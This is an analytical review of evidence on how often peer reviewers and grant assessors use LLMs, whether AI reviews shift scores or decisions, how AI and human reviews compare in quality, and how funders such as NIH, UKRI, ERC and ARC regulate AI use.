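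The best outside support for Pangram's result comes from Shen and Wang, who ran their classifier on the reviews of about 500 ICLR papers a year. It flagged 133 of 1,818 reviews for ICLR 2024 (7.3%) and 392 of 1,961 for ICLR 2025 (20%). One LLM, DeepSeek Reasoner, generated all the artificial reviews in the classifier's training set from a single prompt. The classifier labelled every 2021 review correctly, but its training set included reviews from that year, so this is little evidence of how well it works on text from ChatGPT or Gemini. Shen and Wang interpret their percentages as estimates of the share of reviews with strong signs of AI and minimal human editing. They expect the true extent of AI assistance to be higher.

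### Why the ICLR figures don't form a trend

| Reviews for | What the figure counts | Source and method | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2024 | Sentences an LLM substantially modified | Liang and colleagues, word frequencies | 10.6% |
| ICLR 2024 | AI-assisted reviews, as a minimum | Russo Latona and colleagues, GPTZero | 15.8% |
| ICLR 2024 | Reviews that resemble wholly AI-written ones | Shen and Wang, own classifier | 7.3% |
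| ICLR 2025 | Reviews that resemble wholly AI-written ones | Shen and Wang, own classifier | 20.0% |
| ICLR 2026 | Fully AI-generated reviews | Emi, Pangram | 21% |
| ICLR 2026 | Reviews with any AI involvement | Emi, Pangram | More than half |

The three figures for ICLR 2024 can all be roughly right. GPTZero flagged 15.8% of reviews. If LLMs wrote about two thirds of the sentences in those reviews and none in the others, they would have written about 10.6% of all sentences. Shen and Wang's classifier was trained only on reviews written entirely by LLMs, so it probably missed many that a person had partly written.

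*Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (Boos, 2026) gives the 2026 results and adds "up from 15.8% at ICLR 2024". The 15.8% covers AI-assisted reviews, so the comparable figure from the later scan lies somewhere between the 21% and the "more than half". The later scan also used a different detector. AI use almost certainly grew between the two conferences, but the difference between the two figures doesn't show by how much.

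Comparisons between years are safer when they use the same detector. The share nearly tripled between ICLR 2024 and ICLR 2025, by Shen and Wang's count. Growth may have nearly stopped after that, but comparing their 20% for 2025 with Pangram's 21% for 2026 can't establish this, because the two detectors have different cutoffs for what counts as AI-written. Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for ICLR 2027 yet. Authors complained about AI-written reviews again in November 2026, but their complaints don't show how common such reviews were.

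### Journals in medicine, management and the natural sciences

Journals took longer to show any change. Liang and colleagues found no significant rise at 15 *Nature* group journals after ChatGPT's release. Shen and Wang found a similar pattern at one of them, *Nature Communications*, where their classifier flagged 1 of 287 reviews from 2023 and 8 of 460 from 2024. In 2025 it flagged 50 of 406, or 12%. Because the sample is small, the classifier could have flagged anywhere from about 9% to 16% if it had been run on all the journal's reviews from that year. The gap between the journal and the conference is wider than the year labels suggest, because reviewers for ICLR 2025 were writing in late 2024.

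In medicine, *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, by Evanko and Di Natale, examined manuscripts and reviews from ten journals of the American Association for Cancer Research. They used Pangram to check 29,544 reviewer comments from 2021 to 2024. According to Slashdot's summary of *Nature*'s report on the study, 5% of the 2024 reviews contained text that an LLM had probably generated. This is well below the conference figures for around that time, even though it counts reviews with any such text, not only those that were "fully AI-generated".

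The most recent journal figures come from *More Versus Better*, in which Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) ran Pangram on 10,389 reviews that the management journal *Organization Science* received between January 2021 and February 2026. By the end of that period, over 30% of reviews scored above 0.15 on Pangram's scale, the team's threshold for counting AI use. The fastest-growing group scored between 0.3 and 0.7, which the team associates with substantial use of AI in writing the review. They describe these cut-offs as judgment calls. They could score only the 79% of reviews that were typed or pasted into the journal's system, and reviewers who upload a PDF may behave differently.

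Gartenberg's team also ran their own article through Pangram, which scored it 8.8% and classed it as human. They had used AI to outline sections, find better phrasing and compare the article with earlier research, then revised heavily by hand. Reviewers who rewrite an LLM's text that thoroughly would also go uncounted.

AI researchers probably use LLMs more readily than cancer specialists do, but they also have heavier reviewing workloads. Plagiarism Today, drawing on *Nature*'s story, says that ICLR reviewers each had two weeks to review five papers. No study has separated the effect of workload on LLM use from the effect of field.

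### What reviewers say they do

Surveys give much higher figures. *Most peer reviewers now use AI, and publishing policy must keep pace*, from the publisher Frontiers (2025), reported that 53% of reviewers use AI tools, based on a survey of 1,645 researchers in May and June 2025. NISO's *New Report Highlights Growth in Use of AI by Peer Reviewers* (2026) breaks this down by region, with 77% in China, 46% in Europe and 31% in North America. A worldwide average therefore depends heavily on how many respondents come from each region.

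IOP Publishing's *AI and Peer Review 2025* (2025) reports that 32% of respondents in the physical sciences said they used AI to help with reviewing. IOP invited 30,570 researchers and 348 replied, just over 1%. People with strong views on AI may well have been more likely to reply, and a third of those who gave a country were in India or China. IOP cites a 2024 survey by another publisher, Wiley, in which 12% said they used AI to help with reviewing, but the samples are too different to show how fast use grew.

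A survey figure of 53% and a detector figure of 12% could both be accurate for the same journal, because these surveys count people and detectors count reviews. A researcher who used an LLM for one of ten reviews can truthfully answer yes to the survey. Surveys also count uses that leave no trace in a review's wording. In IOP's survey, the most common use was to improve the flow and grammar of an already written review, and the next was to digest or summarise the paper. Someone who reads an LLM's summary and then writes the review unaided counts as an AI user in the survey, but Pangram would classify the review as human-written.

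### Allowed, undisclosed or forbidden

None of the ICLR percentages measures misconduct. Reviewers for the 2026 conference could use an LLM if they disclosed it, according to ICLR's *ICLR 2026 Response to LLM-Generated Papers and Reviews* (2025). Pangram would give a review tidied by an LLM the same score whether or not the reviewer had disclosed this. Emi thinks the fully AI-generated reviews were likely violations because the reviewer was presenting an outside opinion as their own. That is probably right for most of the 21%, but it is unfair to any reviewer who supplied the criticisms, had an LLM write them up and disclosed it.

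Counts of AI-written reviews are easier to interpret while a ban on LLMs applies, because every correct flag is then a violation, even if an LLM only polished the review. The American Association for Cancer Research had prohibited its reviewers from using LLMs, and it told *Nature* that use was rising "in spite of us prohibiting that usage", as quoted in Briefly's *AI tool detects LLM-generated text in research papers and peer reviews*. ICML 2026 also banned some of its reviewers from using LLMs, and some of them admitted using them anyway in an anonymous survey by Kim and colleagues.

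Counting reviews flagged as AI-written can also miss breaches of confidentiality. According to IOP, most publishers forbid reviewers to upload any part of a manuscript to an AI tool, though many let them use an LLM to improve their wording if they disclose it. A reviewer who uploads an unpublished paper for a summary but writes the whole review themselves leaves no AI-written text for a detector to find.

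## Does AI reviewing change the verdict on a paper?

AI reviewing probably raises scores a little, though the evidence is weak. At ICLR 2024, reviews with signs of AI gave slightly higher scores than human reviews of the same papers. In a randomized trial at ICML 2026, letting reviewers use LLMs made no visible difference to scores or acceptances, but the trial compared two sets of rules, and many reviewers broke them. Neither study can show whether AI reviews lead a conference to accept the wrong papers. Such errors may be a bigger danger than higher scores, because several reviews from the same LLM are likely to share their mistakes.

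### Matched papers at ICLR 2024

Russo Latona and colleagues, who found signs of AI in about one in six ICLR 2024 reviews, also tested whether those reviews were more generous. Because AI-assisted and human reviewers may have had different papers, the team compared scores given to the same paper, using the 3,357 submissions with at least one AI-assisted review and at least two human ones. Scores in AI-assisted reviews were 0.14 points higher on average, on a scale from 1 to 10 where the line between rejection and acceptance fell between 5 and 6. The gap was 0.45 points on papers to which another human reviewer had given a 1.

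If one review in four is 0.14 points higher, the paper's average rises by less than 0.04, which may be too small to change any decisions. To find out, the team matched papers in pairs. One paper in each pair had exactly one AI-assisted review. The other had the same number of reviews, all human, and all but one of its scores matched the first paper's human scores. For example, a paper with human scores of 6 and 5 and an AI-assisted 8 might be paired with one that had human scores of 6, 5 and 7. The team let the remaining score differ because a higher score is one way an AI-assisted review could help a paper. From the possible matches, the team picked the paper whose abstract and reviews were closest in content.

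ICLR accepted papers with an AI-assisted review 3.1 percentage points more often than matched papers with only human reviews. The difference was 4.9 points for borderline papers, whose shared human scores averaged at least 5 but less than 6. ICLR accepted 73.6% of the borderline papers with only human reviews. Borderline papers made up about a fifth of the matched sample.

The statistical support for the borderline result is weak. If AI-assisted reviews had no effect, a difference that large would occur by chance about 2.4% of the time. The team divided the papers into seven groups by score, and only the borderline group showed a significant difference. With seven groups, the chance that at least one would show such a significant difference by luck is about 16%. The result is more credible, though, because borderline papers are where one would have expected an effect.

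A bigger problem is that nobody randomly assigned reviewers to use AI. Liang and colleagues found more AI text in reviews written close to the deadline and in those from less confident reviewers. A hurried reviewer who is unsure of the subject might give a cautious 6 with or without an LLM. Comparing reviews of the same paper doesn't solve this, because the reviewers themselves differ.

A very small hidden bias could undermine the borderline result. In a perfectly matched pair, each paper has a 50% chance of being the one with the AI-assisted review. Russo Latona's team calculated that the result could lose its statistical significance if some unrecorded factor raised that chance to just over 52% for one of the papers. The study also can't distinguish a reviewer who had an LLM tidy a finished review from one who copied the LLM's verdict, though only the second use would plausibly change a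 score.

### The randomized trial at ICML 2026

Kim and colleagues ran a randomized trial with the organisers of ICML 2026, which avoided the problem of hidden differences between reviewers. The conference had two policies for its main track. The conservative policy banned any use of LLMs in reviewing. The permissive one let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses, or draft the review.

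Authors could insist on the conservative policy, and they did so for 7,041 of the 23,918 main-track papers. The organisers moved a random tenth of the remaining 16,877 papers to the conservative policy and left the rest under the permissive one.

| | Moved to conservative policy (1,686 papers) | Left under permissive policy (15,191 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Mean score, from 1 to 6 | 3.31 | 3.32 |
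| Reviewers' mean confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Mean length of a review | 3,383 characters | 3,633 characters |
| Reviews that Pangram classed as human-written (sample) | 58.8% | 37.0% |

The organisers also randomly assigned 1,008 reviewers to the conservative policy and 912 to the permissive one. These reviewers had all said they would accept either policy, and their assigned papers all allowed the permissive one. On the 940 papers with at least one reviewer from each group, the two groups' scores differed by an average of 0.002 points.

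The only consistent difference was length. Permissive reviews were about 7% longer in the comparison of papers and 5.5% longer in the comparison of reviewers. Area chairs also rated the reviews of permissive papers slightly higher, but the gap halved when Kim's team adjusted for length, and it disappeared in the comparison of reviewers. Area chairs may like longer reviews. Kim's team cites an experiment at NeurIPS 2022 in which evaluators gave higher ratings to reviews that the experimenters had padded without adding anything useful.

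### What the trial can rule out

The organisers randomized the policy but could not control whether reviewers used an LLM. More than a fifth of the conservative-policy reviewers who answered a later survey admitted using one, and some permissive-policy reviewers used none. Permissive papers could also have conservative-policy reviewers. As a result, the share of reviews with signs of AI differed by only about 22 percentage points between the two groups of papers. If AI use changes the score a reviewer gives, the average scores of the two groups would differ by only about a fifth of that change.

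The trial's result is consistent with the effect on scores that Russo Latona and colleagues reported at ICLR. Given the trial's margin of error, reviews with signs of AI could score papers from about 0.1 points lower to 0.2 points higher than human reviews do on ICML's six-point scale. The ICLR gap of 0.14 points on a ten-point scale is equivalent to about 0.08 points on ICML's scale, well inside that range.

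The acceptance results are harder to reconcile. ICML papers had just under four reviews each, so a permissive paper had on average about 0.8 more reviews with signs of AI than a conservative one. If each of those raised the chance of acceptance by 3.1 percentage points, as at ICLR, ICML would have accepted permissive papers about 2.6 points more often. It accepted them 0.5 points less often, with a margin of error of about 2.2 points. But the ICLR estimate is very uncertain, and the true effect there could be well under one point, which would be consistent with both studies. Or reviewers in 2026 may have used LLMs in ways that affected their verdicts less.

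Neither policy allowed an LLM to write the review, so the trial did not compare AI-written reviews with human ones. Some reviewers had an LLM write their reviews anyway, but their numbers may not have differed much between the two policies. The hidden-phrase test flagged about 1.5% of reviews under the conservative policy and 2.9% under the permissive one. The lack of an effect is therefore not evidence that AI-written reviews are harmless.

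Average scores and acceptance rates can also hide mistakes that cancel out. If AI reviews caused ICML to accept 100 weak papers in place of 100 strong ones, the acceptance rate would stay the same, and the mean score might too. Detecting this harm requires judging the reviews themselves.

### Are AI reviews better than human ones?

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared AI reviews with human reviews written under unusually good conditions. The 134 human reviews, covering 124 papers, came from rapidPeer, a Harvard-based service that pays outside experts well to comment on drafts before journal submission. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the review they received as high or very high quality. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed the same papers twice, once with the human reviewers' instructions and no tools, and once with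 a custom prompt and web search.

King and Worthington used GPT-5.5 as the judge so that no model would grade its own developer's work. GPT-5.5 was given every pair of reviews in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 picked it both times (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*). It picked the AI review in every pair (Turner, 2026, *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*). In a later check, GPT-5.5 was also given the manuscript, and the AI review still won in at least 132 of the 134 pairs.

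Earlier research had found that LLM judges can prefer AI-written text, so King and Worthington had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style. The LLM judge still preferred the AI reviews. They also asked three former journal editors to judge ten of the pairs without telling them that AI had written any of the reviews. The editors chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments. The AI reviews cited no fabricated sources and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human reviewers' rate.

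The editors' verdict of 26 out of 30 is weaker evidence than it looks, because it covers only ten papers. But given the style test as well, a preference for AI prose alone is unlikely to explain the wide margin. A more serious limitation is that rapidPeer tells its reviewers to be comprehensive and helpful, and not to focus on whether the paper is good enough for a particular journal. LLMs are good at producing long lists of useful suggestions. Turner finds the results impressive but notes that they don't address a review's other job, helping an editor decide what to publish.

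Rajakumar, Sankaran, Ashok and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion from 119 articles in the medical journal *BMJ Open*, where human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. They concluded that AI can screen for basic errors but lacks insight, critical judgment and awareness of context.

The choice of LLM, its instructions and what each team measured probably explain this disagreement better than the quality of the human reviewers does. Counting the variety of points in a review is a different test from asking which of two reviews is better overall. Ordinary journal reviewers beat an LLM while well-paid experts lost to one, which is the opposite of what we would expect if reviewer quality were the cause.

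A third comparison, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), falls between these two. In it, 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They judged GPT-5.2's review at least as good as the best human review on 48.6% of papers, and at least as good as the worst on 73.4%. The AI reviewers raised significant problems more often than even the best human reviewer, but were correct less often. King and Worthington, who tested a newer model, found the AI reviews more accurate. AI reviewers may have improved, and the two teams may also have counted errors differently. An editor would still be wise to check an AI reviewer's factual claims before passing them to the author.

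Only one of these comparisons tested the verdict directly. In *AI as a peer reviewer*, Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2026) had LLMs review 40 manuscripts from a cardiology journal, half accepted and half rejected. Two investigators put the AI reviews and the journal's 77 original reviews into a common format and removed signs of AI style. Two editors then rated the reviews without knowing which ones AI had written. The AI reviews scored higher on five of seven criteria, including balance and precision.

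The AI's recommendation matched the journal's decision on 27 of the 40 manuscripts (67.5%). The human reviewers' majority recommendation matched the decision on 23 of the 32 manuscripts where they weren't tied (71.9%). With so few manuscripts, the difference means little. The comparison also favours the human reviewers, since the journal had their reviews when it made its decision. A match doesn't prove that a recommendation was right either, because all 20 rejected manuscripts have since been published.

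### Lenient models and harsh ones

People often say that LLMs review papers too leniently, and some clearly do. *Current capabilities of large language models as peer reviewers* describes a test on 300 manuscripts submitted to ophthalmology journals. Human reviewers recommended rejecting 73.3% of them, while ChatGPT and Gemini each recommended rejecting 2%.

Other LLMs are far too harsh. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, had four of them review 200 articles that had already passed peer review and been published in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and 17 other journals. The LLMs recommended major revision or rejection in 75.6% of the reviews. The rate ranged from 17.5% for the mildest model to 100% for the harshest, and a reviewer that recommends major changes to every article doesn't help an editor choose between them.

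The models were harsh, but they often missed serious errors. Hamroun inserted one serious flaw in the methods or statistics of each manuscript, and the models' detection rates ranged from 17.0% to 60.5%. Kim and colleagues mention an earlier experiment at a machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw. The flaws and papers were different, so the figures don't show that LLMs are better at finding errors, but they do suggest that human reviewers often miss them too.

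Models also differ when they review the same papers under the same conditions. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), six AI reviewers rated 150 papers that came with a statement that the authors had used no AI. Four rated 80% to 99% of the papers "weak accept" or higher, while the other two did so for 7% to 17%. Their rankings of the papers didn't agree much either, with correlations ranging from 0.15 to 0.66, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

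These differences matter because reviewers choose their own LLMs. Some papers have a reviewer who relies on a lenient LLM, some have one who relies on a harsh LLM, and many have neither. The area chair usually can't tell which papers these are, so a paper's score depends partly on luck. If every paper had one review from the same lenient model, the area chair could allow for its leniency, and no paper would gain much over another.

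LLM reviews also tend to vary less than human ones. In the cardiology comparison, the AI reviews' total quality scores were less than half as spread out as the human reviews'. The AI reviews all recommended major revision or rejection, whereas the human recommendations ranged from acceptance to rejection. Consistent quality spares authors the occasional useless review, but uniform verdicts are less helpful to an editor, who also needs to know which papers are exceptionally good.

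### Scores that change from run to run

An LLM may also give different scores when it reviews the same paper repeatedly. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) describes a test of this by Zongrui Yang's team at the University of Auckland, published on 14 October 2026. The team generated nearly 14,000 reviews of 200 papers from ICLR 2025 and 2026, with each model reviewing every paper ten times under identical conditions. GPT-6 Sol was the most consistent, but it gave the same score all ten times for only 56.5% of papers. Two other OpenAI models did so for about a third or less.

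Few people would meet Voss's standard, by which a reviewer who gives a paper 6 one week and 7 the next has failed at the most basic task. In the same study, all ten scores were within one point of each other for at least 91.5% of papers, whichever model did the reviewing. In the cardiology comparison, by contrast, two human reviewers disagreed a fifth of the time about whether to reject the same manuscript.

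Other models score less consistently. *Style over Substance?* (2026) reports a smaller test in which six LLMs each reviewed ten papers ten times. For four of them, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the standard deviation of the scores for one paper was about half a point. For Gemini 3.5 Flash it was 1.24 points, so two runs on the same paper would typically differ by more than a point, which could change the recommendation on a borderline paper. A reviewer could also rerun the model until it gave the score they wanted, and nobody reading the review would know.

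Averaging several runs reduces this random variation but doesn't correct a model's leniency. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026), GPT-4o-mini, an old model, rated each of 232 papers five times from the abstract alone. Averaging two runs improved its ranking of the papers somewhat, and further runs added nothing. When a score of 6 or more counted as acceptance, its agreement with the correct outcomes was barely better than chance, however many runs were averaged, because its scores were too high. Agreement improved a good deal when the researchers moved the cut-off so that the model rejected about the right share of papers. A lenient model's scores can therefore still be useful to someone who knows how lenient it is.

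### When several reviewers make the same mistake

Conferences ask for several reviews because one reviewer's mistake usually matters less when the others are right. Suppose each of five reviewers has a 20% chance of reaching the wrong verdict on a paper, and the conference follows the majority. If their mistakes are independent, a wrong decision requires at least three of them to be wrong at once. The probability is

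10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

or about 6%. The numbers 10 and 5 count the ways of choosing which three or four of the reviewers are wrong. Now suppose that all five paste the paper into the same LLM, which also errs 20% of the time, and that it gives all of them the same verdict. Whenever it is wrong, all five are wrong, so the majority is wrong 20% of the time. The four extra reviews have added nothing, but the area chair sees five people in agreement and will probably be more confident than usual.

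Even fewer than five copies can do damage. If two of the five reviewers use the same LLM and the other three work independently, the majority is wrong about 10% of the time. With three copies, the LLM decides the outcome and the error rate is back to 20%. A single AI review among four human ones doesn't cause this harm, provided that its mistakes are independent of theirs. AAAI-26, another AI conference, added one openly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each paper, which keeps the number of copies known.

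If the ICLR 2026 reviews that Pangram labelled fully AI-generated were spread at random, roughly one paper in five would have had two or more of them. Many of those reviewers will have used different LLMs, so one might expect their mistakes to be more independent.

Different LLMs share many of their mistakes, however. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #20* (2026) describes a study that Yuxiang Wei and colleagues released on 3 December 2026. Eight models from different families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, reviewed 1,404 submissions to six machine learning conferences. Measured by agreement with independent human ratings, the panel of eight was equivalent to only about 2.4 to 3 human reviewers. The eight reviews together missed between 33% and 47% of the weaknesses that the human reviewers had identified, although this measure did not count problems that only the models noticed.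 When the models read each other's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings.

Wei's team then asked nine AI systems to decide whether to accept each paper. All nine accepted one conference-rejected paper after reading AI reviews of it, but most rejected it after reading the original human reviews. Across all submissions, the nine unanimously contradicted the conference's decision 11.2% of the time with AI reviews and 5.8% of the time with human ones.

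That comparison probably exaggerates the harm. The conferences based their decisions on the same human reviews that the adjudicators read in the second case, so we would expect closer agreement there. Conferences also make wrong decisions, and the AI systems may have been right in some of the cases where they unanimously disagreed. Still, if nine systems agreed on the wrong answer, an area chair who assumed they had reached it separately would find their agreement very persuasive.

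Human reviewers aren't fully independent either, since they share training and fashions. Shared mistakes also matter less as models become more accurate. In the example above, an LLM that erred only 5% of the time would be a better guide than a majority of five people who each erred 20% of the time. But its mistakes would still be the same for everyone who used it, which would make them easier to exploit. Authors can tailor their papers to AI reviewers, and Ananya (2026) reports in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* that these reviewers are not hard to deceive.

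## What happens in grant evaluation?

Researchers often use LLMs to write grant applications, and most funders allow this within limits. Funders don't let assessors use an LLM to judge applications, but almost nobody outside the funders can check whether assessors comply. The best-documented breach happened in 2023 at the Australian Research Council (ARC), and applicants could prove it only because an assessor had been careless.

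Misuse is harder to spot in grants than in papers. Funders keep applications confidential because they contain unpublished ideas, and they seldom publish the assessments, so an outside company couldn't scan them as Pangram scanned the ICLR reviews. Applicants see only the reports on their own work, and may not have enough information to challenge them. ARC applicants didn't receive scores with their reports, according to The Guardian's *Are Australian Research Council reports being written by ChatGPT?* (2023), so they couldn't point out inconsistencies between the two. A rejected applicant may also have to wait for next year's round, while an author can send a rejected paper to another journal the following week.

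### AI-written applications

Applications to 12 funders rose by an average of 57% between 2022 and 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026). The increase ranged from 14% for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships. James Wilsdon, who co-wrote the analysis, argues in the Research on Research Institute's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* that generative AI probably explains a significant part of the rise, because the sharp increases began soon after ChatGPT's launch.

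The timing is consistent with AI causing the increase, but other causes are plausible too. *The challenges of grant assessment reform* (Salmon, 2026) also points to tighter finances, which leave researchers with fewer opportunities and more pressure to win the remaining ones. Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI* reports that applications to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public funder, rose by more than 80% in seven years while the number of grants halved. That period began well before ChatGPT. When each application is less likely to succeed, researchers have to submit more of them, whether or not they use an LLM.

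The wording of successful applications gives more direct evidence. In *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, Naser (2026) counted how often 68 words and phrases that LLMs overuse appeared in 221,425 abstracts of funded grants. After ChatGPT's release, their frequency rose by 52% at the US National Science Foundation (NSF), 27% at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 54% at UKRI. To estimate how many abstracts had substantial AI help, Naser set two frequency thresholds, one that only 5% of the older abstracts had exceeded and one that only 1% had, and measured how many more of the new abstracts exceeded each. Depending on the threshold, the excess was between 4.0% and 8.4% at NSF, 2.8% and 6.8% at UKRI, and 1.4% and 3.7% at NIH. Naser treats these figures as minimums.

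Since the peak in 2024–2025, the frequency of the listed words has fallen at NSF and UKRI but kept rising at NIH. The fall may mean that researchers are using LLMs less or that newer models avoid these words, and Naser's data can't distinguish the two. An application usually takes most of a year to become an award, so the rise at NIH isn't evidence that its 2025 restrictions have failed.

### Success and distinctiveness at NIH and NSF

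Published awards can't show whether AI use helps an application succeed, because they exclude rejected applications. For *The Rise of Large Language Models*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) obtained all applications, funded and rejected, from two large US universities, about 1,600 to NSF and 4,100 to NIH. The applications had start dates from 2021 to 2025. The team estimated the AI share of each abstract with Liang's word-frequency method. From 2023 on, the abstracts formed two groups, one with almost no AI text and one centred on an estimated AI share of roughly 10–15% of sentences.

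They then measured how distinctive each project was. A language model converted every abstract into a list of numbers representing its content, and the team calculated each abstract's average distance from all those the same agency had funded the year before. They compared each researcher's applications with one another, so that a generally conventional scientist who liked LLMs wouldn't distort the result. In all four datasets, projects with more AI text tended to be less distinctive. Among NSF awards, projects at the 75th percentile of AI use ranked about 5 percentile points lower in distinctiveness than those at the 25th. Among NIH awards, the difference was about 4 points.

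The difference probably lies in the projects themselves rather than the wording, because average distinctiveness hardly changed when Qian and colleagues had an LLM rewrite abstracts from 2021. But LLM use may not have caused the difference. As they acknowledge, researchers may turn to an LLM more often for safe, incremental projects. The word-frequency method is also unreliable for single texts, and an abstract full of stock phrases could look both AI-written and conventional.

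At NIH, the same increase in AI use was associated with a chance of funding about 4 percentage points higher, a substantial advantage when most applicants are rejected. NIH awards with more AI text also led to about 5% more publications, but no detectable increase in the number of highly cited ones. The team found no significant link between AI use and funding at NSF, but they had less than half as many NSF applications, so they could more easily have missed one. They suggest that NIH reviewers may prefer incremental projects that look feasible, and that LLMs help researchers write proposals that fit this preference, but they didn't test this.

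### What applicants have to disclose

In 2025 NIH introduced the strictest of these rules for applicants. Some researchers had submitted more than 40 applications in a single round, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *NIH to reject research applications written by AI*. NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025) announced that, from the 25 September deadline, NIH would not consider applications that AI had "substantially developed", in whole or in any section. It also limited each investigator to six applications a year. Only 1.3% of applicants had exceeded six in 2024, so the cap stops extreme cases but not a general rise, such as many applicants submitting two applications instead of one.

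Applicants may still use AI in limited ways, and NIH's notice sets no threshold for "substantially developed" by AI. Some universities have added their own safeguards. UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications* requires investigators to certify that the application contains their own original ideas and that no section was substantially developed by AI. According to the University of Rochester, if NIH discovers AI use after making an award, it may refer the case to the federal Office of Research Integrity as possible misconduct and take enforcement action in the meantime. Becker's reports that NIH uses AI-detection software, but such software mostly assesses wording, while the agency's stated concern is whether the ideas are original.

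NSF encourages applicants to disclose AI use and holds them responsible for accuracy and originality. In Britain, UKRI's *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment* asks applicants to be open about substantive uses, such as developing hypotheses or generating an abstract. It doesn't ask them to disclose using AI to translate text or improve their English. A declaration doesn't affect the assessment, and assessors must not speculate about whether an applicant used AI. If UKRI learns that an allegation of misconduct has been upheld, even in part, it can reject the application, end existing funding or bar the applicant indefinitely.

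UKRI, Wellcome and five other British bodies share a more general position, set out in the Research Funders Policy Group's *Funders joint statement* (revised June 2026). They forbid applicants to generate an application or a section "without human involvement" and recommend acknowledging AI output. This is far more permissive than NIH's rule. A researcher who had an LLM draft a whole section and then revised it would probably satisfy the British funders but break the NIH rule. Wellcome's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) in our grant application process* goes further than the joint statement by requiring applicants to declare their use of generative AI, with some exceptions. Wellcome also promises to investigate concerns about misuse.

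The European Research Council (ERC) has let applicants use AI since at least 2023, provided they take full responsibility for the text. The ARC takes a similar approach, but also expects applicants to be open about their AI use if it asks.

Funders that specialise in AI safety research seem to have published very little about AI-written applications, and no counts of them. The closest example is CRANE, a British cybersecurity research network whose 2026 call covered human oversight of AI and protection against unsafe AI behaviour. CRANE let applicants use AI tools, made them responsible for the content and did not ask them to disclose that use (CRANE, 2026).

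### The Australian Research Council case

On 30 June 2023, ARC Tracker, a Twitter account run by an Australian academic, revealed that several applicants to the Australian Research Council (ARC) had received assessments that only restated their proposals. They had applied for Discovery Projects grants, one of the ARC's most prestigious schemes (Research Professional News, 2023). One assessment ended with the words "Regenerate response", which was the label of a ChatGPT button at the time. Its recipient told the Guardian that it was "quite a positive report" but bland, like reading one's own writing. The ARC removed the assessment after a complaint.

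The button label is close to proof that the assessor had copied something from ChatGPT. The other cases are less certain. ARC Tracker's owner had read four assessments that they considered unmistakably ChatGPT's work and knew of four more suspected ones, but a tired human can also write generic, repetitive praise. The ARC had more than 7,000 assessors in 2021–22, so eight suspect reports are almost no evidence of how common the practice was.

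Overwork is a plausible motive. Researchers with ARC grants have to assess other applications as a condition of their funding, much like reciprocal reviewers at conferences. The ARC may ask them to assess up to 20 a year, each typically 50 to 100 pages long.

The education minister, Jason Clare, called the use of AI "not acceptable" and told the ARC to prevent it. On 7 July the ARC banned assessors from using generative AI and said it would remove any assessment it suspected of breaking the rule. It did not say how it would check, according to Research Professional News' *Use of generative artificial intelligence by grant assessors could “compromise integrity”*. ARC Tracker's owner wanted applicants to be able to flag "zombie reviews" that repeat an application, whether or not AI wrote them. That would have been easier to enforce, since an applicant can show that a review contains no analysis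 without having to prove who wrote it.

No comparable case at another funder seems to have become public since, but this is only weak evidence that such cases are rare. When Research Professional News asked whether the ARC had found any AI use, the council refused to disclose "confidential information". A funder can remove a bad assessment without anyone but the applicant knowing, and applicants have little reason to report a favourable one. The applicant who complained in 2023 lost a positive assessment by doing so. If the assessor had been slightly more careful and deleted the button label, the applicant would have had only a suspicion.

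### What assessors may do

NIH acted before the Australian allegations became public. On 23 June 2023 it banned assessors from using online generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques, according to Library Learning Space (2023), after a group of researchers warned that allowing this would set "a dangerous precedent". In December 2023 NSF barred its reviewers from uploading any part of a proposal to AI tools it had not approved.

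The ARC relaxed its ban in April 2026. Its *Policy on Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the ARC's grants programs* (ARC, 2026) lets assessors use AI to correct and format a report they have drafted, but not to help form an opinion of the application. Under the policy, entering application material into a public chatbot is still a serious breach of confidentiality. Australia's medical research council, the NHMRC, adopted a similar policy at the same time. The *Statement from the CEOs of ARC and NHMRC* (Wesselingh and Roessner, 2026) advises treating anything typed into a generative AI tool as potentially public.

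ERC's *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026) gives the most detailed explanation, which rests on two separate principles. The first is confidentiality, which rules out uploading a proposal to ChatGPT. The second is that reviewers must not delegate the evaluation. They therefore can't use a model to summarise a proposal instead of reading it in full, even if the model runs privately on their own computer. They also can't have an AI write a first draft of their review for them to edit, or ask an LLM whether their review has missed anything important. They may use a secure tool to expand their bullet points into paragraphs, provided it adds no judgments. An AI detector would probably flag the resulting report even though the reviewer had followed the rules.

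| Funder | What assessors may use generative AI for | Must they disclose it? | Stated consequences of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | Nothing in their critiques | No permitted use to disclose | Penalties for breaking peer review rules |
| UKRI | Refining language, without entering any of the application | No stated duty | Bans from reviewing or applying, loss of funding |
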